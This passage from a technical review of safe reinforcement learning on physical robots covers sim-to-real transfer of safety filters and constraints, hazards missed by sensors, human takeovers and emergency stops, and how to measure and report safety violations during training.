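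The Jackal policy also had some room for error. Its cost started to count 0.5 m from an obstacle, 10 cm before the distance that ended an episode as a collision, and training limited the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes instead of all of them. If nine episodes have zero cost and a tenth has a cost of 30, the overall average of 3 meets a limit of 10, but the average of the worst 10% is 30, which exceeds it. In simulation, this policy collided less often than six alternatives, whose collision rates ranged from 4% to 36%. The paper gives real-world rates only for this policy, so it doesn't show whether the extra caution helped on hardware.

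### Measuring the robot first

The best evidence that a learned safety mechanism can still work after transfer to hardware comes from *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026). A robot hand with 16 joints had to repeatedly move an object in its fingers from one position to another without dropping it. The hand was held at six angles, including palm down.

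Before training, the researchers recorded one of the hand's motors on a test bench and fitted a model of the motor to the recordings. To find the delays in the joint readings, commands and camera, they played the same movement on the real and simulated hands and shifted one recording in time until the two matched. During training, they varied friction, mass, sensor noise and delays, and randomly pushed the object.

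They trained the task policy first, then froze it and trained a second network to correct its commands. At each step until the object fell, this filter earned

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + w\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2/16}$$

where $\delta$ is the list of 16 corrections. With no correction the reward is 1. With $w = 0.5$, a correction of half the command range on every joint earns 0.67. The filter therefore learns to keep the object in the hand while changing the commands as little as possible. Users can adjust $w$ on the robot, and a lower value lets the filter intervene more.

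The hand then attempted 4,800 goals over 13.3 hours. It used either a motion-capture system that tracked the object or a depth camera on the wrist:

| Sensing and object | Goals per version | Drops without filter | Drops with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture, four objects | 1,200 | 16 | 4 |
| Depth camera, lightbulb, rubber duck and knife | 900 | 37 | 6 |
| Depth camera, wineglass | 300 | 51 | 40 |

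With motion capture, the filter lowered the share of goals reached from 95.2% to 91.5%. Its performance can depend heavily on sensing, as the wineglass shows. For the knife and the wineglass, position estimates from real camera images were occasionally far off, which didn't happen in simulation. The filter still prevented most of the knife's drops, so bad estimates don't always make it fail.

This filter outputs corrections directly instead of comparing a critic's score with a threshold, so the experiment doesn't show that such scores carry over to hardware. Chuang and colleagues also trained filters that rely on a critic, but compared them only in simulation. There, at a similar drop rate, the hand reached 82% of goals with a critic-based filter and 91% with the direct one. Neither the policy nor the filter kept learning on the real hand.

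Measurement requires recordings from the real robot and a simulator that includes the effects to be measured. *Physical AI* points out that no data can distinguish between two sets of physical parameters that produce the same motion. For example, a cart with twice the mass and twice the motor strength speeds up and slows down exactly like the original, but it hits a wall with twice the energy.

### Randomising the simulator

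Engineers who can't measure a quantity can vary it. In domain randomization, the policy trains in many versions of the simulator, each with its own friction, mass or delay drawn from a range that the engineers choose. With a safety budget $d$, the usual requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[C_{\xi}(\pi)\right] \le d$$

where $C_\xi(\pi)$ is the policy's expected cost in the simulator with parameters $\xi$. The range has to include something close to the real robot, but even then the constraint limits only the average over simulators. A car that slides into a tyre on one simulated floor can still meet its budget if it does well on the others. If the real floor resembles that one, the car may break the constraint in every run.

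*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes policies trained with domain randomization for a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped. The policies met their cost limits in simulation but exceeded them by a wide margin on both robots. Unlike the models on the Franka arm, they learned under an explicit cost budget, so this is direct evidence that a policy trained to satisfy a constraint can violate it after transfer.

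### Adding a cost for uncertainty

The same paper proposes a remedy and derives it from a bound on the real cost. In simpler notation,

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[C_{\xi}(\pi)\right] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D(s,a)\right]$$

Here $D(s,a)$ is the distance between the next state in the simulator and the next state on the robot, and $L$ is how fast the expected future cost changes with the state. Suppose being 10 cm closer to an obstacle raises the expected future cost by 1, so $L$ is 10 per metre. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a simulator wrong by 1 mm at every step could understate the real cost by about 1.

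Nobody can measure $D$ without running the robot. SPiDR therefore replaces it with the disagreement between simulators. From the same state and action, $n$ randomised simulators each predict the next state. The variance of their predictions, added up over all the state variables, is $v(s,a)$, and the policy trains on the cost

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

Suppose the simulated carts brake at different rates, from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s². The simulators' predictions agree while the carts coast, but after one step of full braking the carts' speeds differ by up to 5 cm/s. Hard braking therefore has a higher cost than gentle braking, so the policy learns to slow down earlier. In tests on three simulated walking robots, eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within budget, and using up to 32 hardly slowed training.

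On the real car and quadruped, SPiDR's policies met the cost limit. The car also earned more reward than with plain domain randomization, which often made it overshoot its target. The quadruped completed every trial without falling. With RAMU, an earlier method for safe learning under uncertain dynamics, the quadruped followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. However, As and colleagues ran RAMU with its default settings. The tests were short, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the quadruped.

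The paper proves that a policy that meets the budget in simulation with a large enough penalty also meets it on the real robot. The required penalty depends on $L$ and $D$, which engineers don't know in advance, so they choose $\lambda$ by experiment. The proof also requires the real robot to be close to the simulated ones. If every simulated cart has the same 20 ms delay, the simulators don't disagree about its effect, so the penalty doesn't account for the extra 0.24 m. SOOPER also penalizes disagreement, but between networks that keep learning from the robot's data.

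SPiDR's proof covers the policy transferred from the simulator, so the guarantee no longer applies once further training on the robot changes that policy. The paper lists combining SPiDR with safe exploration on the robot as future work.

### Adding a stage between simulator and robot

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) splits the move from simulation to hardware into two smaller steps, for a robot that navigates indoors using its own camera. In the first stage, the robot learns a task policy, a recovery policy and a safety critic based on reachability analysis. In the second stage, called Lab, training continues under more realistic conditions, and the recovery policy takes over when the critic raises an alarm. Despite its name, Lab was a high-fidelity simulator, according to As and colleagues, so the critic is first exposed to changed conditions where a missed alarm damages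 nothing.

For the last step, to the real world, the researchers use PAC-Bayes theory, which turns results in a sample of environments into a guarantee for new ones. Training produces a probability distribution $P$ over policies instead of a single policy. In one common form, the guarantee is that, with probability $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true success rate} \ge \text{measured success rate} - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

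where $N$ is the number of training environments and $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ measures how far training has moved the distribution from its starting point $P_0$. With illustrative values of 2 for this distance and 0.01 for $\delta$, a measured rate of 95% guarantees 73% after 100 environments and 88% after 1,000. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* gives lower bounds of 70% to 90% on performance and safety in unseen environments, and the researchers tested the method with a quadruped in ten real indoor spaces.

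The guarantee assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones. A real office meets this assumption only if its layout, floor and lighting could have been generated in the simulation. Engineers have to judge whether they could, because the theory provides no way to check. The bound is also an average over environments, so a robot that is safe in 90% of offices may still hit something every day in one of the others.

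Engineers can also leave the final choice of policy until the robot is running. According to As and colleagues, Kaushik and colleagues (2022) trained a varied collection of policies in simulation, then used safe Bayesian optimization with data from the real system to choose among them. Engineers then need to know less about the gap between simulation and hardware, but safe Bayesian optimization needs a safe starting point, so they still need one policy that is safe on the real robot.

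## Which accidents happen because no constraint or sensor catches them?

The remedies for the sim-to-real gap depend on engineers knowing what to measure, vary or penalise, and every safety method has a similar limit. A filter enforces only the constraints engineers gave it, and a safety critic learns only from violations a person or sensor recorded. Most methods also protect the robot only while its policy is acting. A robot can therefore break something even when its safety method works as designed. Human takeovers and emergency stops prevent some of these accidents but miss others and can cause new ones.

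### Hazards nobody wrote down

*Dex-One2Many* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) trained a robot hand with 20 joints to grasp objects and use tools. The policy learned entirely in simulation and then ran on the real hand without further training. It drove the real hand's coupler into the table, and the coupler came loose from the robot. The simulator didn't model the coupler detaching, so the same contact had done no harm during training and the policy hadn't learned to avoid it.

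The policy outputs speeds for the palm and fingertips, and a separate controller converts them into joint speeds. The researchers added one constraint to that controller:

$$\varphi(q) + \nabla\varphi(q)^{\top}\dot{q}\,\Delta t \ge \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the list of joint angles, $\dot{q}$ the joint speeds, $\varphi$ the smallest distance between hand and table, $\Delta t$ the control interval and $\varepsilon$ the required clearance. If the hand is 2 cm above the table, the clearance is 5 mm and the interval is 0.1 s, the hand may descend at no more than 15 cm/s. The constraint prevented the collision without retraining, although the paper shows this in pictures and gives no failure count.

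Engineers could have installed this ordinary safety filter before the first run, but nothing in the simulation indicated the hazard. The filter may also limit the robot, because a clearance that protects the coupler could keep the fingers from reaching a thin object on the table.

A robot's sensors can also miss a hazard. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that learns to walk by training on its own hardware. The robot sometimes got tangled in its power and communication cables. Its inputs are its joint angles and speeds, its body's motion and its heading, and its reward measures only progress, so neither accounts for the cables. Narrower joint limits would not help the robot locate them, and the researchers would need a sensor that does before they could write a constraint for the cables.

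In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that safety covers collisions, force limits and any loss of the ability to recover during a long task. For example, a robot may pick up a plug slightly askew without breaking any limit, then jam it in the socket several steps later. A constraint on the final push would come too late to correct the grasp.

Designers can avoid listing every cause of damage by penalising the damage itself. *OopsieVerse* (2026) does this in simulation, where the robot loses reward in proportion to the damage the simulator detects. Policies trained from scratch with this penalty completed over 80% of their tasks safely. But the simulator has to model each kind of damage, and a simulator without a detachable coupler would have recorded no damage in Lee and colleagues' case.

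### Errors in the cost signal

Even a hazard on the designers' list needs something to detect it. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces HIL-SERL, which adds human corrections to SERL-style training. A classifier detects from camera images whether the robot has completed its task. People steer the robot for about five minutes to collect some 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, and the classifier trained on them is usually more than 95% accurate.

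A classifier that is right 95% of the time may be good enough for judging success, but a collision detector with the same accuracy would do badly because collisions are rare. Suppose one step in 1,000 involves a collision, and the detector catches 95% of collisions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps. It then raises about 50 false alarms for each real collision. If the safety budget allows 25 collisions per 1,000 steps, the false alarms alone exceed it, and training penalises even a policy that never touches anything.

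If a collision detector misses half of all collisions at random, a policy can have twice as many as its budget allows. If the detector relies on a camera that never shows the robot's elbow, every elbow collision has a recorded cost of zero. When the quickest route scrapes the elbow along a shelf, training moves the policy towards that route, and the recorded cost still meets the budget.

In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI coding agents write the programs that judge real-robot experiments. The program for threading a zip tie checks two camera views to prevent false positives. It takes up to 150 ms per decision, which hardly matters for recording a success. If a collision detector took 150 ms, a gripper moving at 10 cm/s would travel another 1.5 cm before the alarm, and the collision might be attributed to a later command than the one that caused it.

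Sensors that measure the robot itself can also be wrong. Suppose a joint has a hard stop at 90 degrees and the cost signal starts at 85. If the sensor reads 6 degrees too low, it reads 84 when the joint hits the stop, and no cost appears. A filter, a critic and a recovery policy that all use this reading will fail together. More training data from the same sensor would not reveal the error.

### When the robot has to touch things

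Most collision constraints keep the robot at a distance from objects. That doesn't work for inserting a peg, polishing a surface or massaging a person, where the distance is zero whether the robot does the job well or badly. Success and damage can look identical to a camera and differ only in force. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed these contact-rich tasks, define them as requiring sustained, changing contact in which motion and force are tightly coupled, which excludes simple pick-and-place and hitting a puck.

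The survey recommends a force envelope, which limits a contact's peak force, how fast the force rises and its impulse (force multiplied by time). Designers can set different limits for different stages of the task or for fragile areas, such as a 5 N limit on a cable. The force and impulse limits catch different kinds of damage. A 40 N spike lasting 5 ms exceeds a 10 N force limit but delivers only 0.2 N·s. A steady 8 N for ten seconds stays under that force limit but delivers 80 N·s, which might be enough to polish through a coat of paint.

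A robot can easily miss a short force spike. If its policy reads force ten times a second, a 5 ms spike falls between readings 95% of the time. A controller that runs a thousand times a second would get about five readings during the spike, so it could record the peak and pass it on as a cost.

A force sensor at the wrist measures only the total force, not how it is spread over the contact area. A push of 10 N produces a pressure of 100 kPa over a square centimetre, but 10 MPa over a square millimetre at the corner of a part. Zhang and colleagues note that touch sensors on the fingers can reveal such concentrated loads before they cause damage.

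Force limits are also hard to choose. If a plug needs 15 N to click into place, a 10 N limit makes the task impossible. According to the survey, public datasets rarely contain many near misses or fast force recordings matched to failures, so designers have few examples to learn from. Kim and colleagues find little formal support for safety in long tasks that involve contact.

### Resets, dropouts and restarts

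Resets happen between episodes, when the learning policy is usually not in control. HIL-SERL's robots either follow a scripted reset motion or wait for a person to put things back. In ENPIRE, a robot that breaks a hard limit fails the task immediately and starts an automated reset, which may begin from an awkward position. If a connector is halfway into its socket and the script moves the arm sideways, the pins can bend. When the algorithm records costs only during episodes, this damage doesn't count against the safety budget, and the critic never learns from it.

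Resets also bring people close to the robot. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that practise tasks on a robot arm and a wheeled robot with two arms, and ask a person only to reset the scene. That person works in the robot's space between trials, so a speed limit or collision check that applies only during trials would not protect them.

The Open Ant's developers avoided most resets by changing the task. The robot walks back and forth, and when it leaves a circle with a 30 cm radius, the rewarded direction flips to point it back inside. They still had to stop it by hand when the cables caught its legs. In five 80-minute trials with a simple learning algorithm, the only interruption was a broken leg, which they repaired within ten minutes. With a more capable algorithm, the robot had to be stopped more often for tangled cables, but it also moved more.

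Restarting a paused robot can be dangerous if the controller still has its old target. Suppose someone bends a leg by 0.8 radians while freeing a cable, and the spring gain is 20 N·m per radian. When the motors switch back on, the joint jerks towards its old position with 16 N·m of torque, possibly while the person's hand is still there. The Open Ant's researchers returned the robot to its starting configuration before they resumed. Software can also reset the target to the measured joint angle before it switches on the motors.

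If communication drops out, the result depends on which link fails and what the last command specified. In HIL-SERL, the training program periodically sends updated policies to the program that runs them. If that link fails, the robot keeps using an older policy. A break between the policy and the motors is more serious. A robot told to reach a position moves there and stops, but one told to move at a set speed keeps moving. For fast tasks, HIL-SERL commands forces directly. If a 5 N command stays active for half a second and the arm behaves like a 5 kg mass starting from rest, it moves 12.5 cm and reaches 0.5 m/s.

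Engineers can add a watchdog, a timer in the motor controller that replaces the last command if no new one arrives in time, but they still have to choose the replacement command.

### What a human takeover prevents

A person watching the robot can catch hazards that nobody listed, such as a cable around a leg. In HIL-SERL, the operator uses a 3D mouse to take control when the policy is stuck or heading for a state the robot can't recover from. Operators step in often at first and less as the policy improves.

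People react too slowly to prevent some accidents, though. If a gripper's target moves into a table at 10 cm/s and the operator takes 0.3 s to respond, the target ends up 3 cm below the surface. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the gripper then presses with 30 N. SERL limits the gap between gripper and target, and with the 5 mm limit used earlier, the steady force would stay at 5 N without anyone reacting. HIL-SERL uses the same kind of limit for contact tasks. A person also can't easily see the difference between 5 N and 30 N.

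Robot hands with many joints are even harder for an operator to rescue. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) notes that small differences in finger timing and the first signs of slipping affect whether a hand with 16 joints succeeds. The operator must notice these early and have a device that can control all the fingers. Lee and colleagues point out that such devices are costly to design and use.

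HIL-SERL also trains the policy on the human's commands. It stores them in two buffers, one for demonstrations and one for the robot's own experience, and draws equally from both for each training batch. The policy's own actions go only into the second buffer. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps and the other holds 20,000, a step from a takeover appears in training 11 times as often as a step the policy took itself, so the policy quickly learns what the person did.

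Long takeovers that end in success can distort what the robot learns. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.97, and a person takes over in a bad position and finishes the task 20 steps later. The estimated value of that position from this data is $0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$, although the policy alone would almost always have failed from there. HIL-SERL's developers warn that this overestimation can make training unstable and advise short, specific corrections. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) addresses a related error, in which successful runs give credit to the poor actions before a takeover. Its method uses the intervention to identify those actions and reduce their credit.

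Successful takeovers also keep accidents out of the data, so the better the operator, the fewer examples of failure the critic can learn from.

One remedy is to treat a takeover as a warning. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of takeovers to shape the reward, and *OHP-RL* (2026) interprets them as evidence of which behaviour people prefer. But operators also step in when the robot is only wasting time, and a critic that counts every takeover as a violation will learn to rate harmless delays as dangerous. Asking operators to mark the reason for each takeover would separate the two cases, but it would give them more work.

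Automated takeovers don't necessarily give the same protection as human ones. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a model to detect unproductive exploration and steer the robot back to a promising state. This reduced human interventions by 57% compared with earlier methods, but the model may miss a collision that is about to happen while the robot is making good progress, such as its elbow hitting a camera. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), keeps human override as a separate safety layer.

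When several controllers can command a robot, designers must decide which one has priority. *Physical AI* calls this intervention authority. A safety filter that also checks the operator's commands may block an unusual but necessary rescue, but without that check a startled operator can push the robot arm past its limits.

### When stopping makes the robot fall

Daneshmand and colleagues state that SafeExplorer does not replace emergency stops, human supervision or hardware safety mechanisms. An emergency stop is useful because it doesn't depend on identifying what went wrong. But the robot must also be safe once stopped, as an arm in free space usually is. An arm that locks its joints while pressing on something may keep pressing.

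A safety stop can make a walking robot fall, because the robot stays up by moving its feet. If the stop cuts power, the legs give way, and a body that drops 20 cm lands at about 2 m/s. The robot can also fall if the stop locks its joints. By the capture-point formula behind the A1's recovery limits, a humanoid walking at 1 m/s with its centre of mass 90 cm above the ground has to place a foot about 30 cm ahead of that centre to stop. If its joints lock before the foot gets there, it tips forward. The quadruped in *Gait in Eight* fell repeatedly when its safety triggers stopped it in mid-stride.

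Cutting the power to a walking robot makes it fall, so a better stop is to take another step, lower the body and then switch off the motors. This controlled stop takes time and needs working motors, sensors and software, and a fault in one of these may be the reason for the stop. Cutting the power still works when the software has crashed, so engineers can provide both, with a power cut if the controlled stop fails. They can also hang the robot from an overhead harness, which catches it whatever has failed but restricts where it can walk and adds another line that its legs can get caught in.

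## How should safety during training be measured and reported?

Most studies give one or two safety figures, such as the number of falls or the constraint cost of the finished policy, and each figure leaves out something readers need to compare methods. For example, a fall count leaves out the times a person caught the robot before it hit the floor, so a low count can make the policy look safer than it is unless the researchers also report the catches. A record without violations also proves little when the robot trained for only minutes or hours.

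### What each measure leaves out

The total number of violations does not reflect how long the robot trained. A robot that falls 10 times in one hour has a lower total than one that falls 20 times in five hours, although it falls two and a half times as often. The total also depends on how researchers count. If a joint stays beyond its limit for 50 control steps, they may record one violation or 50.

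Dividing the number of violations by training time corrects for the length of training, but the unit matters. One violation per 10,000 steps means one every 8 minutes for a quadruped that receives 20 commands a second, and one every 3 minutes for a race car that receives 60. Hours are ambiguous too. Smith and colleagues trained a quadruped to walk in 20 minutes, but only about 17 of those minutes produced data, and the rest were spent on resets, compiling code and turning the robot round. A rate also doesn't show when the violations happened. Ten falls in the first ten minutes of an hour suggest that the robot learned from them, while ten falls spread evenly over the hour suggest that it didn't.

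Some studies measure the size of violations. In the race-car experiment of *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the cost is the kinetic energy that the car loses in collisions. A crash therefore has a higher cost than a tap, but adding up the energies can hide the difference. If the car stops completely each time, sixteen taps at 0.5 metres per second have the same total cost as one hit at 2 metres per second, though perhaps only the hit causes damage.

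The worst episode shows how bad things got but not how often. It also tends to look worse the longer a robot trains, because each episode is another chance of a bad one. In simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues reported the largest cost recorded at any point in training, a stricter standard than an average over training. But they estimated costs from batches of 128 episodes, so the largest value appears to be the worst batch average. A single episode with a cost of 640 among 127 with no cost would raise that average by only 5.

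Measuring only the final policy's safety leaves out everything that happened during training. This is suitable for a policy that learned in a simulator, but it gives little information about safe exploration.

Intervention counts indicate how much help the robot needed, but a low count can also mean that the operator wasn't paying attention, and a high count can come from a cautious operator. Papers therefore need to report interventions and violations together. Two robots may both train without falling, but if one needed two hundred rescues and the other needed none, their policies are very different.

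Relative improvements leave out the starting point. Daneshmand and colleagues measured how much a quadruped's commands change from one step to the next, and found that this fell by 89% during fine-tuning with SLowRL and by 39% when they fine-tuned all the weights. Both methods started from the same policy, so comparing them is reasonable. But readers can't use these percentages to compare either robot with one in another study, because a robot that starts at 10 and improves by 89% is still jerkier than one that starts at 1 and improves by 39%.

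### One number for success and safety

Thananjeyan and colleagues combined success and safety in a single score for Recovery RL:

$$\frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{violations} + 1}$$

One score adds one to the number of successes and one to the number of violations, then divides the first by the second. Adding one avoids dividing by zero. A robot with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 100/10 = 10, and a robot with 9 successes and no violations scores 10/1 = 10, though the first might suit a laboratory with cheap spare parts and the second a hospital. A robot that never moves scores 1, the same as one with 50 successes and 50 violations.

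The score also depends on how long the robot trains. If the robot has no violations, the score is the number of successes plus one, so training ten times as long raises it about tenfold. But if successes and violations both occur at steady rates, the score settles near the ratio of the success rate to the violation rate.

Averaging the score over runs can give a lucky run too much weight. Suppose three runs each have 99 successes, with 0, 9 and 9 violations. Their scores are 100, 10 and 10, which average 40. Pooling the three runs before scoring gives (297 + 1)/(18 + 1), or about 16.

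Thananjeyan and colleagues avoid some of these problems by also plotting successes and violations separately and showing all three hardware runs of each method. But they tuned every algorithm to maximise the ratio, so the comparison doesn't show how safe the other methods could be if tuned only to avoid collisions.

Their reward curves also need careful reading because they leave out episodes with violations. Including those episodes would count against algorithms that violate constraints often. As a result, a method that crashes in nine of ten episodes and does well in the tenth looks as good as one that always does well. On the surgical robot, the method without constraints doesn't appear in the reward plot because it never made progress from the harder of the two starting positions.

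### From Safety Gym to current benchmarks

Before there was a standard way to measure harm during training, researchers used their own counts, such as manual resets (Eysenbach and colleagues) or episodes with a violation (Dalal and colleagues). OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave the field a shared set of simulated tasks and a common way to compare how well algorithms avoid harmful mistakes while learning. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formulation of safe exploration and tested several algorithms as baselines.

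They also proposed a measure that covers the whole of training, often called the cost rate:

$$\text{cost rate} = \frac{\text{total cost over all of training}}{\text{total number of steps}}$$

A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe events happened while the robot learned, which the final policy's cost doesn't measure. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 corresponds to an average cost of 25 per episode. Because the cost rate is an average, it doesn't show when the costs occurred. A robot that incurs a cost of 50 per episode in the first half of training and none in the second half has the same cost rate as one that incurs 25 per episode throughout.

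The cost rate suits a simulator, where a robot that touches a hazard incurs a cost and continues. On hardware, a violation can end the episode or the whole experiment. If a robot breaks a leg after ten minutes and the researchers abandon the run, the cost rate over the completed steps doesn't show that the training failed.

Later benchmarks also use simulation. *GUARD* (2023) builds on Safety Gym and aims to let researchers add new algorithms and tasks to a common platform. Many comparisons still rank algorithms by the reward and safety of the finished policy, as Wagner and colleagues did when they tested their method, SB-TRPO, on Safety Gymnasium tasks. *Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses one set of measures for training and another for testing. None of this work provides an agreed standard for physical robots.

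Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected researchers to move from simulators to training directly in the real world, because simulators are poor at modelling things like human behaviour, but that move has been slow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2025) found that the more mature robot systems often learn entirely in simulation and then run on hardware without further training. For those systems, the cost of the finished policy is the right thing to measure, which may explain why that measure remains so common.

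### How little a clean record proves

Suppose each episode has the same probability $p$ of a violation and the episodes are independent. The chance of $n$ episodes in a row without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 9.5%, a robot still gets through 30 episodes cleanly about one time in 20. Thirty clean episodes therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%$$

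For larger numbers of episodes, $3/n$ is a good approximation.

| Clean episodes | Highest violation rate still compatible | Time on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 40 minutes |
| 100 | 3% | 2.2 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 6.7 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 67 hours |

The times assume 20-second episodes and a minute for each reset. For a toy car, ruling out a 1% chance of a collision may be enough. For an arm that works next to a person and performs hundreds of movements a day, even a 0.1% chance per movement could mean a collision every few days.

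Reporting the same record per step makes it sound better without adding any evidence. Thirty episodes of 1,000 steps without a violation are 30,000 steps without one, which rule out a violation rate above 0.01% per step. But a robot with that rate would still have a violation in 9.5% of its episodes.

The calculation also works for time. Yang and colleagues' quadruped didn't fall during 45 minutes of learning to walk efficiently. If falls occur independently and at a constant rate, this is compatible with up to four falls an hour, but not with anything like the 108 falls an hour of the fastest policy in *Gait in Eight*, which fell 15 times in 500 seconds. A short period without falls can show a large improvement over a robot that falls often, but it can't show that falls are rare.

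Small differences between methods are even harder to establish. Suppose two equally safe methods each run for 30 episodes and have three violations in total. The chance that all three come from the same method is about 24%, so three violations against none is weak evidence that one method is safer.

### Why episodes in one run are not independent

The probability of a violation changes during training as the policy changes. If the outcomes are otherwise independent, 30 episodes without a violation still give an upper bound of 9.5% on the average violation rate over those episodes. The larger problem is that one episode can affect the next.

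Episodes within a training run affect one another. A bad policy update can cause a series of falls, because later policies start from the damaged weights and learn from the same data. A lucky start can keep the robot in easy situations for the rest of the run. The robot may learn from a fall to avoid another, or the fall may crack a gear and make another more likely. Episodes in a run also usually share a robot, a floor and a starting policy. Smith and colleagues trained their quadruped four times in the same place, partly to see how much results vary with such conditions, including the state of the hardware and how often someone redirected the robot.

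Suppose one training run in five wrecks the robot and the other four have no violations. Three runs of 100 episodes each would all be clean with probability 0.8³, or 51%. Someone who saw three clean runs and treated the 300 episodes as independent would conclude that the violation rate is below 1% per episode, even though one run in five wrecks the robot.

Counting whole runs gives a more honest limit:

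| Clean runs | Highest share of runs with a violation still compatible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 59 | 5% |

Doing 59 runs on a robot is impractical for almost everyone. Three runs without a safety violation are still useful evidence that a method can work safely, but they are much weaker evidence that it usually does.

After training, the researchers can freeze the policy and test it in 300 new episodes, which are much closer to independent than the training episodes, particularly if the starting positions vary. They can't test every intermediate policy this way. Wendl and colleagues ran 128 episodes per intermediate policy in simulation, which would take nearly three hours per policy on a robot with 20-second episodes and one-minute resets.

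### What ten studies recorded

Tang and colleagues sorted studies of robot learning into six levels, from tests only in simulation to use in commercial products. They had to judge each study by its reported experiments, and many papers reported only a single real-world trial. The levels depend on how varied the test conditions were, so they don't show how much damage a robot did while learning.

All ten studies below trained on physical robots. The column on earlier violations and takeovers covers anything that could keep harm or near-harm out of the main count, including automatic recoveries.

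| Study | Robot | Runs | Training time | What counted as a violation | Earlier violations and takeovers | Comparison on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Unitree A1 quadruped | 4 on flat ground, 1 on each of 4 other surfaces | 20 min per run | No count; a 30-degree lean ended the episode | Human lifts not counted | None |
| *Gait in Eight* | 12 kg quadruped | 6 combinations of task and command type | About 8 min for walking forward | Falls | No earlier training data | Two types of command |
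| Yang and colleagues | Unitree A1 | 3 skills | 28–45 min per skill | Falls | Automatic recoveries given as a share of steps | Recovery RL, for the first batch of one skill |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | da Vinci surgical robot | 3 per method | Not given in minutes | Collisions, judged by a trained network | 649 violating steps listed but left out of the score | Two other methods |
| Daneshmand and colleagues (SLowRL) | Unitree Go2 quadruped | 4 | 60 min | Falls, collisions, joint-limit violations | Automatic recoveries not counted | Fine-tuning all weights |
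| Wendl and colleagues | Race car | 5 | Given in iterations | Collision energy, time outside the arena | None to count, as the prior came from simulation | Starting policy only |
| *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Race car | 3 | 75 episodes | Collision energy | Cost during a warm-up shown | Same method with only the average prediction |
| Shithil and Liu | Franka arm | 3 per method | 3 hours per run | Too much force, entering forbidden areas | 200 recoveries from near-failures, before the count began | Three other versions |
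| Liu, Yu and colleagues (AutoSERL) | Two robot arms | 6 tasks | 8–45 min per task | No count | Interventions counted | SERL and human correction |
| *The Open Ant* | Small quadruped | 5 with the simpler algorithm | 80 min per run | No count | Interruptions reported | Two learning algorithms |

Three of the ten studies report no count of violations. The others count such different things, including falls, collisions detected by a network and joules of lost energy, that their rates can't be compared. The two race-car studies, which overlapping teams produced, come closest to sharing a definition. Smith and colleagues' comparison with eight earlier studies lists each robot and its command type, resets, terrain and amount of training data, but not its falls.

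Researchers who repeated an experiment usually did so three to five times. By the calculation above, even five runs without a violation would be compatible with a violation in almost half of all runs. Most training also lasted an hour or less, so rare accidents had little chance to occur.

The main count of safety failures often leaves out those that happen before the reported training run. Thananjeyan and colleagues list the collisions they staged before training, but these don't lower Recovery RL's score. Falls during development can also go uncounted. Smith and colleagues' 20-minute runs came after early trials that led them to change the default pose and the reward, and the falls in those trials are not in the record. A laboratory repeating the experiment on a new robot may need a similar period of trial and error.

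Papers also differ in how they record takeovers. When someone picks up Smith and colleagues' robot, it receives a reward of zero and keeps training, but the results don't include the lift. Daneshmand and colleagues report the number of failures but not how often the recovery policy prevented one. Yang and colleagues report both falls and recoveries, so readers can tell that a hand-designed controller did most of the two-leg balancing.

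Half of the studies trained a baseline, either a competing method or a simpler version of their own, on the same robot for the full training run. The others compared variants of their own method, ran a partial test, or made no comparison on hardware, because an unsafe baseline can break the robot. Without a baseline, though, a low number of falls may only mean that the task was easy.

Unclear writing can make careful measurements unusable. SLowRL reports no failures in any run in its text, but its table lists an average of two for jumping. Another sentence has the letter x where the number of jumping failures without protection should be. The counts may also come from simulation, so readers can't use them as evidence about hardware.

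### What a study should report

A study of safe exploration on a robot should include the following:

- A definition of each violation, what detects it and how often the detector is wrong. For the surgical robot, a trained network decided when a collision had happened, so the collision count is only as accurate as that network.
- A log of every violation, with the run, the time and a measure of size such as force or impact speed. Readers can then work out the total, the rate and the worst episode for themselves.
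- The number of episodes, the hours of movement and the command rate for each run. Without these, nobody can convert violations per step into violations per hour.
- All earlier time on the robot, including recorded failures, tuning and abandoned runs, with the violations that happened then. A method that needs 600 deliberate collisions before it starts may suit a sturdy arm and be useless for a humanoid.
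- Separate counts of human takeovers, automatic recoveries and emergency stops, with the reason for each. A takeover to save time shouldn't look like a narrow escape.
- Results for each run, including runs that the researchers stopped early. Reporting only the mean can hide the one run that went badly wrong.
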